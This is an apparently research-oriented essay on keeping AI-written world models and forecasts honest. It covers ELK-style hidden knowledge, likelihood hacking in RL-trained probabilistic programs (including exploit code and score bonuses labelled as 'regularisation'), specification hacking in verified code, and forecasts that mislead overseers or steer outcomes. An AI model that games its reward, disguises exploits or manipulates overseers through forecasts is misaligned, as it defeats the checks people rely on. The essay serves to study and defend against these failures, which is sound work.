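This answer is weaker when the two meanings of a sentence agree on everything people can check. "The diamond is in the room" could come to mean that the diamond is there, or that careful investigators would conclude it is, and the verified facts might fit either reading. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan was likely to prove hard, and he named the possibility that the variables' meanings might drift. He has arguments that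 they shouldn't but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the system uses the words as an ordinary language model would. That test would catch a private meaning for "diamond" but would help less with a human simulator, which uses words exactly as people do.

The experience with bottlenecks bears on the first strand. When the Predictor answers without the Explainer, its answer has the same weakness as the energy-based model's. The system may produce sensible statements on request, but its answer needn't be based on them, and LawZero would have to show that it is.

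Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs that nobody can express in ordinary language, and that these would never appear in an explanation. They argue that safety doesn't depend on revealing such beliefs, because their theorem still limits the chance of a dangerous Predictor, provided the theorem's two constants are small.

In the same talk, Bengio described how a system could be honest without revealing everything. For each statement, the Predictor in effect answers "true", "false" or "unknown". He argues that with enough data and computing power, it might say "unknown" about something it could have worked out, but it wouldn't confidently assert a falsehood. An overseer who refuses to act on "unknown" would lose some opportunities but stay safe. In the vault example, the overseer would turn down any plan for which the system couldn't confirm that the diamond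 was still there.

The disagreement is therefore about the undetectable theft in the last row of the vault table. LawZero expects the answer to be "it's gone" or "unknown". The sceptics argue that training might just as well produce a confident "it's there".

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test this in a simulated vault, where they would know what had happened. They would train one small model with LawZero's method and an ordinary language model of the same size on the same underlying data. The data would include camera records, people's statements about them, and verified facts from cases that people could check. The researchers would leave out the facts in every case where the tampering would fool a viewer.

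They would first have to confirm that each model had information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. A model that predicts the rip in advance must have some information about the screen. The researchers could then ask, before anything has visibly gone wrong, whether the diamond is in the room. If a model predicts the rip but gives a confident answer that the diamond is safe, it has failed in the way the sceptics describe.

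A second measurement would show whether the forecast depends on the stated variables. The researchers could change the probability of "someone has covered the camera" and see whether the forecast changes as it should.

One success with a small model wouldn't settle much, because the sceptics expect trouble when the AI system understands far more than its overseers. The researchers would need to repeat the test with larger models and more complicated tampering. If false reassurance became more common as the gap in understanding grew, that would support the sceptics, even if the smallest models were honest. Answers that stayed correct, or changed to "unknown", would favour LawZero. LawZero's planned small-scale comparisons, which already include measuring deception, would be a natural place to start.

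The hardest version would involve a concept that the overseers lack. The researchers could remove every mention of camera tampering from the text that both models learn from, but leave its effects in the footage. A model might then predict the effects without words for the cause. LawZero concedes that its method might not reveal such knowledge, so the useful result would be whether the model still answers "unknown" when asked about the diamond.

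## Does rewarding fit produce a valid model?

Validity should be easier to check than candour or adequacy, because it depends only on the program. But training an author to score well for fit can still reward invalid programs.

This is likelihood hacking, which Karwowski and colleagues define to include any program whose probabilities, summed over every data set it might have received, do not equal one. For continuous measurements, such as water levels, an integral replaces the sum. A program that also takes settings as input, such as the height of the dam, counts as likelihood hacking if the total is wrong for even one setting, since training could lead the AI to that setting.

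### How a program can be invalid

The uniform model of the spillway gate gave the record (yes, yes, no) a probability of 1/12, which is a log score of −2.48. Suppose the author adds a line at the end:

```
p ~ Uniform(0, 1)
for each storm i:
    observe jam[i] from YesNo(p)
add 3 to the score
```

The score is now −2.48 + 3 = +0.52, which would mean a probability of 1.67. The program still makes the same forecast for the next storm, but it now outscores every possible valid program, since none can score above zero on yes/no data.

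Adding to the score is the crudest method. Here are some others, applied to the same three storms:

| What the program does | Probability it reports for (yes, yes, no) | Log score | Total for all eight records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 1/12 | −2.48 | 1 |
| Adds 3 to the score | 1.67 | +0.52 | 20.1 |
| Ignores the record | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Sets each storm's jam rate to that storm's own result | 1 | 0 | 8 |
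| Doubles the probability of each result in each storm | 2/3 | −0.41 | 8 |
| Counts each storm twice | 1/105 | −4.65 | 0.34 |

Only one of these five programs has a positive score, which shows that it is invalid. Two others score exactly zero, the same as a valid program that predicted the record with certainty.

The last program is invalid but scores worse than the honest one, so training would discourage it. Counting data twice can raise the score when the data are continuous, because the program then reports a density, which can be greater than one. If a gauge is accurate to about 5 cm and the program works in metres, the density at the true level is about 8, which gives an honest log score of +2.1. Counting the reading twice raises that to +4.2. Since the honest score is also positive, an overseer with continuous data can't treat a positive score as a sign of trouble.

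### The training runs

Karwowski and colleagues tested whether training would produce such programs. They trained the language model Qwen3-4B to write PyMC programs. At each step, the model wrote 160 programs for each of five prompts. For each prompt, the researchers drew a rate at random, generated three yes/no observations from it, and scored all 160 programs on those observations. The instructions listed `pm.Potential`, PyMC's command for adding a number to the score, among the constructs the model could use.

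A single exploit can dominate a training step because the training method compares each program's score with the average for its prompt. Suppose 159 programs score −2 and one exploit scores +20. The average is −1.86, so the update pushes the model towards the exploit with a weight of 21.9 and away from each of the other programs with a weight of only 0.14.

Every five steps, the researchers took 5 to 10 programs, estimated the probability each program gave to each of the eight possible records, and added up the eight probabilities. By step 5, one of the eight programs they checked in each run was invalid. The highest scores ranged from +7 to +20, and +20 was a cap the researchers had set to keep training stable. A score of +7 corresponds to a "probability" of about 1,100.

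| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Programs that ran | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with an added score term | 804 | 606 |
| Programs with a positive score | 64 | 42 |
| Programs that reached the cap | 5 | 12 |

The simplest exploit added a constant 9.21, which multiplies the probability of every record by 10,000. Another added a bonus that grew as the rate approached one half. It was labelled "regularisation", the usual name for a term that discourages extreme estimates. Other labels included "smoothness" and "bias_prior". The labels may not have been deliberate, since language models learn from many programs that use these names for such terms. Either way, a reviewer who skimmed the code could easily mistake the term for good practice. In two of the ten patterns the researchers catalogued, the bonus was close to zero for any single draw from the fitted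 model and appeared only in the full average over the unknown quantities.

These exploits remained rare. In the first run, only 0.37% of the programs that executed had a positive score, and in the second, 0.25% did. In a wider audit of six runs without any safeguard, 11 of 961 sampled programs were invalid, or about 1.1%. It's unclear how many of them training caused. A simple classifier flagged 0.8% of 1,400 programs by seven language models that hadn't had this training, but Qwen3-4B wasn't one of the seven. One exploit that scored +7.62 came from step 0, apparently before training had changed the model. So the experiments show that a small language model finds likelihood hacks quickly, but not that 30 steps of training make it rely on them.

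Despite the 1% figure, an overseer who picked the highest-scoring program from either run would have picked an invalid one, because every program that scored above +3 contained an added score term.

A second experiment gave a harder task to a larger AI, a language model with 7 billion weights. The model wrote Stan programs to fit a straight line to data, and its reward was based on how well each program predicted data points not used in the fitting. This reward subtracts one score from another for the same program, so a constant bonus cancels out. Training still produced programs that exploited the reward. One added the squared distance between the line and each data point to its score, so its reward rose as the line's fit got worse. It received a reward of 1,842, compared with an average of about −3.

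This is good evidence that testing on fresh data doesn't prevent likelihood hacking, but the run provides little evidence of how often training leads to it. The share of prompts that produced a hack did not clearly rise over 200 steps, and by the end only about 5% of the model's programs were distinct. Some prompts also included sample code that broke the rules described below, such as an example that scored the same data twice.

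### Three rules that keep the total at one

Karwowski and colleagues define a restricted language in which likelihood hacking is impossible. It has three rules:

1. The program must observe each data point exactly once, and can't use it for anything else beforehand.
2. The program can't add arbitrary numbers to its score.
3. The program can't add two distributions together. It can mix them, with weights that sum to one.

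Their theorem says that the total is one for every program that obeys these rules. The gate model shows why. For a fixed jam rate p, the probability of a record is a product with one factor for each storm. Adding up all eight records therefore means adding up the two possible results of each storm separately:

∫₀¹ [p + (1 − p)] × [p + (1 − p)] × [p + (1 − p)] dp = ∫₀¹ 1 dp = 1

Each violation of the rules spoils one part of this calculation. Counting a storm twice changes its bracket to p² + (1 − p)², which is less than one unless p is 0 or 1. Ignoring a storm leaves a factor of 1 for yes and 1 for no, so its bracket becomes 2. Doubling the probability of each result also makes the bracket 2. Adding 3 to the score multiplies the whole integral by e³, or about 20.

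The first rule still lets later storms depend on earlier ones. For example, a jam might damage the gate and make the next jam more likely. Once the program has observed the first storm, it can use the result to set the rate for the second. We can find the total probability by starting with the last storm. The probabilities of its two results sum to one whatever happened before, which leaves the same problem with one storm fewer. The general proof goes through the program piece by piece in much the same way.

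The theorem covers every program in the language, so no amount of training pressure can produce an exception. That is a much stronger assurance than a list of known tricks could give. But the language is idealised, with exact arithmetic and no recursion. Real programs round numbers and can overflow, and the proof doesn't cover the resulting errors.

### What the score measures once programs are valid

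Validity also gives the score a clear meaning. Let h(y) be the true probability of a data set y, and q(y) the probability that a valid program gives it. If fresh data keep arriving from the true distribution, the program's average score is

Σ h(y) log q(y) = Σ h(y) log h(y) − KL(h‖q)

The first term on the right is the same for every program. The second, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the program's distribution is from the true one:

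KL(h‖q) = Σ h(y) log [h(y) / q(y)]

The KL divergence between the true distribution and a program's distribution is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) state this as Gibbs' inequality in *Calibration, Not Compilation*. It follows that no valid program can score higher on average than the true distribution, and that the program with the highest average score is the one with the smallest divergence from it.

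Suppose the gate really jams in 20% of storms, and several programs each give a probability of a jam in the next storm.

| Program's jam rate | Average log score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.500 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.640 | 0.140 |
| 50% | −0.693 | 0.193 |
| 50%, with 1 added to the score | +0.307 | Not defined |

The invalid program in the last row scores far better than the others, even though its rate is wrong. The inequality holds only if q sums to one, so the argument for rewarding fit fails if the author can write invalid programs.

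If the author can't, this is a point in favour of fit rewards. An author rewarded when the operator agreed to raise the water level did well by stating a jam rate of 5%, whereas one rewarded only for fit to fresh data does best by stating 20%.

But the ranking doesn't reflect the operator's potential losses. The program that outputs 5% ranks above the one that outputs 50%, although the first could lead to a flood and the second only to a half-empty reservoir. The divergence also compares distributions of observed data, so very different models of the gate can have the same divergence, even zero.

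### Checkers for real languages

Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers based on the rules. *SafePyMC* inspects the model that a PyMC program builds, before fitting. It rejects added score terms, custom densities, and observations that don't come from the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted the uniform model, which contains no exploit.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers took the 20 exploits from the highest-scoring programs. Added score terms were the main trick in those programs, so banning `pm.Potential` was enough to catch them all. The test also included only one honest program, which is too few to measure false alarms. In a larger check of 37,339 programs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 that had a positive score. The researchers audited 108 of those numerically and found evidence of likelihood hacking in 86, but couldn't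 settle the other 22. They warn that SafePyMC can never be complete, because a Python program can change its own objects while it runs.

Stan's stricter syntax makes a stronger check possible. *SafeStan* reads a Stan program without running it and enforces the rules of the safe language. The researchers used a light version of it during 12 steps of training, after translating each PyMC program into Stan. Of the 4,800 programs, 250 failed to run and the rest were translated. The safeguard penalised eight programs. Five only mentioned `pm.Potential` in a comment, which triggered a crude text filter, and the other three broke the rules.

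In another 12-step run, GPT-5.2 judged the programs instead. It classified five of 9,203 programs as likelihood hacking, and the researchers penalised the three it classified with the most confidence.

Audits found no invalid programs among 638 sampled from three runs with a safeguard, but only 218 of these came from the SafeStan run. At the 1.1% rate in runs without a safeguard, one would expect two or three invalid programs among 218, so finding none could easily be luck. The runs with a safeguard were also short. In the abstract printed in the conference proceedings, Karwowski and colleagues wrote that SafeStan "suppresses LH under optimisation pressure". In their later text, they claim only that the checkers rejected every family of exploits the researchers had found, which the evidence supports better.

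The set-up also had a loophole, because programs that failed to translate into Stan would have skipped the check and kept their reward. No program failed to translate in the 12 training steps, but an author trained for longer could learn to write code that the translator can't handle. It would be safer to give such programs no reward.

### What the rules exclude

The rules also forbid some valid statistical models. To find out how often, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 published Stan models and asked a language model to translate each into SafeStan. They ran the originals and the translations to check that the results matched.

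| Result | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change needed | 315 | 27% |
| Minor, mechanical changes | 406 | 35% |
| Major changes needed | 442 | 38% |

So 62% fitted with at most minor changes. The share ranged by source from 49% in one standard collection to 88% in a set of teaching examples.

The most common obstacle, in 164 models, was an *improper prior*, such as one that treats every number from minus infinity to infinity as equally plausible, so its probabilities can't add up to one. These models can still give sensible estimates, but they have no meaningful marginal likelihood to compare them by. Another 40 models mix two or more distributions by hand, which SafeStan could handle with an extra command. The researchers project that fixing both problems would raise the share to 79.5%.

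Many of the remaining models would be harder to accommodate, including those for censored data, where the instrument records only that a value passed some limit. A river gauge does this when a flood rises past the top of its scale, so a flood modeller would probably miss having these models. An overseer could still allow an exception after a trusted person had checked the code, as long as the AI that wrote it couldn't grant itself exceptions.

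### Specification hacking

Likelihood hacking exploits a score that the program can alter. Experiments with verified software show what can happen when the checker itself works perfectly.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny. Each task came with a formal specification, and the reward was highest when Dafny's verifier proved that the program met it. Programs that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit. The average reward on tasks kept out of training rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

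Tan then looked at the model's answers to five tasks. One was a puzzle about packing cowbells into boxes, but its specification required only that the answer be zero or more, and the model's program returned 0. Another task was to find the area of a farm. Its specification included a function that calculated the area, and the model's program called that function. Tan calls both answers *specification hacking*, but the verifier was right to accept them because they met the specifications.

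Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. For a cleaner test, Tan took a broader benchmark and had Claude Opus 4.5 grade each specification for faithfulness, difficulty and how much of the solution it gave away. This left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. In a new run on these, the reward on unseen tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. The drop partly reflects harder tasks, but it suggests that the first run's score overstated the model's skill. A later version, with a larger model and up to four attempts per task, verified 31% of unseen tasks, nearly always on the first attempt. Several things changed at once, so it's unclear which helped.

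A model can also change the specification instead of exploiting a weak one. It might delete a requirement, or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, block both routes. They fix the specification in advance, compare it with the one in the submitted program, and look for unproved assumptions. Their rewards put the possible outcomes in a strict order:

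| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof with a forbidden assumption | −2 or lower |

Cheating therefore never earns a higher reward than an honest attempt, even a poor one. With this reward, the share of unseen Dafny tasks for which a model could write a program and prove it correct rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward, the share reached 71.0%.

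Like the safe probabilistic language, this method prevents the author from controlling the score. It worked very well on what it measured. But Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to world modelling. A language model had to repair real software projects, and for each repair it wrote a patch and a separate program that modelled how the repaired code should behave. Before training on this task, the program passed verification in 76.1% of attempts, but only 59.6% of the patches passed the project's own hidden tests. So in at least 16.5% of attempts, a verified program accompanied a patch that failed those tests. This was possible because the proof covered only the program, and nothing ensured that the patch matched it. Training raised the two pass rates to 88.1% and 72.5% at best.

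When an AI system also writes the specification, the overseer has even less basis for trust. *SpecRL* (2026) points out that a specification can pass verification while allowing behaviour that the program could never produce. It therefore rewards specifications for rejecting examples of such behaviour. An AI that writes a world model is in a similar position, because the model is itself the claim about how the world behaves. The overseer supplies the data, and a small or unrepresentative data set is the statistical counterpart of a weak specification.

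### What a valid model can still get wrong

This program obeys all three rules:

```
observe jam[1] from YesNo(1)
observe jam[2] from YesNo(1)
observe jam[3] from YesNo(0)
```

The program gives (yes, yes, no) a probability of one and every other record a probability of zero, so the probabilities sum to one. Its log score is zero, the best a valid program can achieve, but it has learned nothing about the gate. Any other record next season would give it a score of minus infinity. An author that has seen the data used for its reward can always write a program like this. The divergence result requires fresh data, so it doesn't apply here. In the yes/no experiment, Karwowski and colleagues based the reward on the training data, so even a perfect validity check would not have stopped the author from memorising that data.

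A subtler version of the problem affects even reasonable models. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) shows that adjusting a model's prior to raise its marginal likelihood can lead to overfitting. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests scoring how well a model predicts some of the data after learning from the rest. An overseer who does this should choose how to split the data and hide the part used for scoring from the AI writing the model.

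Language models write many wrong programs even without pressure to score well. Xu and colleagues asked language models to write probabilistic programs from neutral descriptions. Of the programs that ran, between 15% and 47% were statistically unsuitable for their data. A typical mistake is to use a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, for counts that vary much more than that. If an operator's program used a Poisson distribution for monthly blockages, it could be valid and correct about the average but assign almost no probability to a disastrous month.

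One way to find such errors is to generate data from the fitted program and check whether they resemble the real data. On a benchmark of 200 flawed programs, Xu and colleagues caught 62% with such diagnostics, and 78% when they also compared each program with a small library of standard models. About 2% of correct programs set off a false alarm. Ordinary software tests caught none of the flawed programs, and news that the tests had passed made models less likely to fix flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 75% of the flaws that don't show in the code when it was told only that its program might be wrong, but 25% when it was told that every test had passed. Each figure comes from about a dozen attempts, but the pattern held when the researchers pooled their results across models. A certificate of validity could likewise make an overseer less likely to look for flaws if they read it as general approval.

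The choice of prior causes a different problem, because the marginal likelihood depends directly on the prior. Suppose a surveyor finds that the reservoir's water gauge reads 3 cm too high, and the survey is accurate to about 1 cm. In one model, the gauge is accurate and the survey was off. In the other, the gauge has a constant error, equally likely to be anywhere within some range.

| Range for the gauge error | Estimated error | Which model the marginal likelihood favours |
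|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 cm either way | 3 cm, give or take 1 | Faulty gauge, 11 to 1 |
| Up to 10 m either way | 3 cm, give or take 1 | Accurate gauge, 9 to 1 |

The two ranges give the same estimate but opposite verdicts, because the wider one spreads its probability over errors that nobody has seen. The proposed repair for improper priors, replacing them with very wide proper ones, makes the programs valid, but their scores then depend on how wide somebody chose to make the prior. An author that has seen the survey could also raise its score by choosing a narrow prior around 3 cm.

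*Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison* (2026) reports the common criticism that arbitrary priors make the comparison arbitrary. The usual safeguard is to repeat the comparison with a range of reasonable priors and see whether the result changes. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) notes that this is quick for simple models but can require too much computation to be practical for complex ones. Where it is practical, the overseer should choose the range of priors, since an AI that wrote one of the models could choose a range that favors its own.

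Finally, the score is usually an estimate, because nobody can calculate the marginal likelihood of a complicated program exactly. A computer approximates it by sampling instead. Even checking the total over all possible records becomes impractical as the data grow, since three storms have eight possible records and 30 storms have more than a billion. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) describes a system that scored thousands of Stan models written by a language model. Its approximation understates the log score on average, which penalises programs that are hard to approximate.

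Scoring errors that would be harmless for one program matter more when the program with the highest score is selected. If 160 equally good programs have random errors of about 0.1 in their log scores, the selected program's score will be nearly 0.3 too high. Reinforcement learning could make this worse by favouring the kinds of program that the approximation scores too highly. Karwowski and colleagues warn that models with intractable likelihoods would allow attacks of this kind, and their rules for valid programs wouldn't prevent these attacks. An overseer could rescore the leading programs with a slower, independent method and keep those results out of the AI's training.

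## Can a scoring rule make honesty pay when the overseer acts on the model?

The argument for rewarding fit depended on fresh data arriving in the same way whatever the program predicts. This fails when someone acts on the prediction, for example when the forecast of a jam leads the operator to service the gate. Researchers have worked out fairly exactly how far a scoring rule can still encourage honesty then, mostly for single probabilities.

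### Why honesty pays when nobody acts on the forecast

A *proper scoring rule* is a reward formula under which reporting one's true probability gives the best average score. If every other report does worse, the rule is *strictly proper*. The log score is strictly proper, and so is squared error, which charges the author (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, where r is the reported probability. If the author believes the probability is p, the average charge is

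p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. The second doesn't contain r, so honesty is best.

This proof assumes that the author cares only about its average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that the squared-error rule isn't proper for someone who would accept a lower average reward to reduce risk. The assumption is probably more accurate for an AI trained to raise its average score than for a human consultant.

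The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certain event. Unlike a weather forecaster, an author whose forecasts influence decisions can change this term.

### The contractor nobody hires

Suppose the operator can hire one of two contractors to repair the gate before the storm season. Contractor A would succeed with probability 0.6 and contractor B with probability 0.1, and the author knows this. The operator asks the author for both probabilities, hires the contractor with the higher reported probability, and penalizes the author by the squared error of the forecast for that contractor.

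| Report for A | Report for B | Operator hires | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.09 |

The author does better by lying about A, and isn't penalized for the lie because nobody finds out what A would have done. An auditor who checked the forecasts against results would find them perfectly calibrated, since contractors rated at 10% succeed 10% of the time.

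The rule favours predictable actions, whether they are good or bad. If A would succeed 95% of the time, an honest prediction would give an error of only 0.0475, and the error would be the same if A would fail 95% of the time. Hudson (2024) gives the extreme case in *Joint Scoring Rules*: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one."

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no *symmetric* scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can ensure that an operator who always picks the best-looking action ends up with the best one. Such a rule gives an honest forecast of 10% the same average score as an honest forecast of 90%, and a better average score than an honest forecast of 60%.

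*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves more broadly that if forecasts can influence actions in any way, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honest forecasts even for the actions people take. For example, if an overseer responded to every accurate forecast by choosing the less predictable of two actions, the AI could score better by misreporting its forecasts for both.

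### Leaving the choice partly to chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, restore honesty by giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing each score by that chance. Suppose the operator hires the better-looking contractor with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An honest author's average charge is

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33

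The hiring probabilities cancel, so the author gains nothing by changing them. Reporting 0.05 for A now raises the average penalty by 0.55², or about 0.30.

Chen and colleagues also prove that strict honesty about every action requires this kind of randomness. If the operator will never hire A, two authors who disagree only about A would get the same average score from any given report, so no formula could make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report.

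The operator gets this honesty by hiring the worse contractor one time in ten, which lowers the chance of a successful repair from 60% to 55%. Hiring B only one time in a thousand would nearly remove that loss, but the operator would then have to multiply B's squared error by 1,000. In the unlikely event that B was hired and succeeded, the honest author would be charged 810. The largest possible charge grows without limit as the chance of hiring B shrinks.

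Hudson adds that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data, and that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. For example, no operator should leave the gate shut in a storm to keep a forecaster honest. The operator could rule out dangerous options in advance, but would have to do so without the author's forecasts, because the author could otherwise steer the decision by making a good option look dangerous.

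### Paying for results

An overseer who insists on taking the best action can reward the author for good results instead. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that every proper rule for this setting amounts to giving or selling the author shares in the overseer's project.

Suppose the operator creates 100 shares that each pay $1 if the repair succeeds. The author recommends a contractor and can then buy shares at 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to $1. An author who recommends A will buy shares until the price reaches 60 cents, which reveals A's 60% chance of success. The average profit is $17.70 for recommending A and only 45 cents for recommending B, so the author has a good reason to recommend the better contractor.

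This works well for a project that either succeeds or fails. With more possible outcomes, the operator can learn the best action and its average value but can't strictly reward honesty about anything else. Suppose a full reservoir is worth 1, a half-full one 0.5 and a flood 0:

| | Flood | Half full | Full | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.5 |
| Reported probabilities | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.5 |

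Under any proper rule of this kind, the author gets the same average score for the false forecast as for the true one. Rewarding the missing detail would give the author a reason to recommend plans whose results are easy to predict.

If the three values capture what the operator cares about, the operator still gets the best plan. But people find it hard to say how many full reservoirs would make up for a flood, and an operator who is unsure would want to see the 45%. Hudson also worries about outcomes that change what the overseer values or reports.

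Boeken and colleagues find a partial way around the limit. If the operator knows that any two plans differ in average value by more than some margin, they can add a strictly proper accuracy bonus smaller than that margin. The bonus is too small to favor a worse plan, but it still rewards a fully honest forecast for the chosen plan. The operator must know the margin before seeing any forecasts. This is plausible for a choice between two very different plans, but much less so for a long list of similar ones.

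Shares have another drawback when the author is an AI system, because they give it a stake in what happens. An author that profits when a gate is repaired would profit from any method of getting it repaired, including ones the operator would never approve. Scientist AI's rule of consequence invariance forbids training on such a reward.

### Removing the reward for predictability

Two other remedies cancel the term p(1 − p), so that the author gains nothing from making the world more predictable.

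Boeken and colleagues estimate the term from repeated cases and subtract it, which leaves an estimate of the forecast's divergence from the true probability. Suppose an operator hires B to repair n similar gates, and a share s of the repairs succeed. For a forecast f, the charge is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

On average this equals (p − f)², which is zero for an honest forecast whether p is 0.1 or 0.6. It works with as few as two repairs, although the penalty is then very noisy. The author no longer gains by steering the operator to B, but it loses nothing by doing so, because the lie about A still isn't penalized. Some important events, such as the failure of a particular dam, also have no repeated cases.

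Hudson adds a second author instead. Each author's penalty is its own squared error minus its rival's, and the operator acts on the more favourable of the two forecasts for each contractor. Suppose both authors report 0.05 for A. Either could switch to the honest 0.6, get A hired and beat the other by about 0.30, so the shared lie isn't stable. An author that overstated B as 0.9 would get B hired and then lose to an honest rival by 0.64.

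Hudson proves that when neither forecaster can gain by changing its own report (an equilibrium), the operator takes the best action and both forecasts for that action are honest. In a toy environment, training on this competitive score improved the forecasts and the decisions, and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

This is the most attractive remedy for AI systems because the operator doesn't have to act at random or put a value on each outcome. But the main proof assumes that both authors know the true probabilities. A rival that doesn't know about a hidden fault in the gate can't improve its score by revealing it, and two copies of the same AI system may well have the same gaps. The score also gives only a weak reason to be honest about actions nobody takes.

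### Forecasts that make themselves true

So far each contractor's chance of success has stayed the same whatever the author says. A forecast can also change the event it describes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

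p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts make themselves true: 10%, 60% and 90%. The formula also shows which forecast a squared-error score would favour:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An author gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly false, and it nearly destroys a bank that would probably have survived an honest forecast of 10%.

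Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, there are cases with exactly one honest answer in which a dishonest answer scores better. In 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was off by 0.10 on average, measured as the distance between the two lists of probabilities. Overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven would give about that distance.

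When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as the overseer likes. But the penalties become very uneven. A mistake near two thirds might cost millions of dollars, while the same mistake near one half costs a few cents. If there are several honest answers, the rule would still favour either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can reduce the error below a certain level, which rises with the forecast's influence.

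Changing the training method works better than changing the score. The developers can hold the resulting probabilities fixed while they adjust the forecast, then see what probabilities the new forecast leads to and repeat. In the bank example, a forecast of 50% leads to a 47.6% chance of a run, so the next forecast is 47.6%, and the forecasts continue down to 10%. Starting from 70%, they climb to 90%. The final forecast is honest either way, and nothing in the training favours a run, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

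Hudson warns that steering could return in other ways, for example if a model searches for high-scoring predictions or if developers keep whichever model scored best while in use. Consequence invariance rules out that kind of selection by developers.

### "If you said this, what would follow?"

Fornasiere and colleagues want to train Scientist AI only on questions that suppose it gives a particular forecast. For the bank, a question might be "If you were to output 60%, how likely would a run be?" Each question has one correct answer, so the Predictor has no choice of forecast to exploit. The middle column of the bank table lists these answers.

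Software outside the Predictor then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = the chance of a run if the system outputs q

In this example, the software would find three forecasts that satisfy the equation, 10%, 60% and 90%, and one must be chosen. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the choice could be made without considering consequences, for instance by picking the least certain forecast, which here would presumably be 60%. Bengio and colleagues let the software choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, including safety, which would favour 10%. If no forecast satisfies the equation, the software can release one that comes close.

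I find no neutral option here, since the choice between 10% and 60% affects whether the bank survives.

 The advantage of putting that choice in ordinary software is that people can read the rule and object to it.

Getting correct answers to the questions is harder, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this "remains an open problem". A newspaper publishes one forecast about a bank on a given day, so there is no record of what a different forecast would have done. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. They would also train the Predictor on questions about interventions, generated from small pieces of causal models. Nobody has shown that what a Predictor learns from toy cases applies to a real bank run.

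The guardrail also depends on these answers, because it has to predict the harm that releasing an answer would cause. A Predictor with no motive to mislead could still approve a dangerous forecast if it misjudged how people would react.

### From one probability to a whole model

A world model makes a forecast for every series of actions the overseer might take, but the overseer takes only one. If the operator can open or shut the gate each day, ten days allow 1,024 different series, and 30 days allow more than a billion. The overseer cannot give each series the real chance of being chosen that Chen and colleagues' method requires.

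Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right for the actions that can occur once the forecaster has given it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right for the other actions. A simulator can be observationally correct and still wrong about everything the operator avoids because of it. Suppose it predicts that opening the gate when the level is above 90 will wash away a bridge downstream. The operator then never opens the gate at that level, so no result can contradict the prediction, and a false prediction would not lower the author's score.

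Even on the branches the operator does visit, a score for fit doesn't reflect which errors would be harmful. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), a study of weather-dependent decisions, describes a rule that does. It penalizes the forecaster by the loss from whichever action the forecast makes look best. That rule is proper when the action doesn't affect the event, as with rainfall, but may not be when it does.

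Written models have an advantage over a list of separate probabilities, because the same few lines of code usually cover many branches. If the simulator understates how much water an open gate releases, the error will show on any day the gate is open. An author that wanted to mislead the operator about one unvisited branch would often need a special case in the code, such as the rule about the bridge. A reader could find that special case and ask for evidence. Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they require future events to share causal mechanisms with past ones.

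A special case isn't proof of dishonesty, though, since some bridges really do wash away. To find out about this one, the operator would need evidence that doesn't depend on opening the gate, such as an engineer's inspection of the foundations.

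## How far a model that fits the data can mislead

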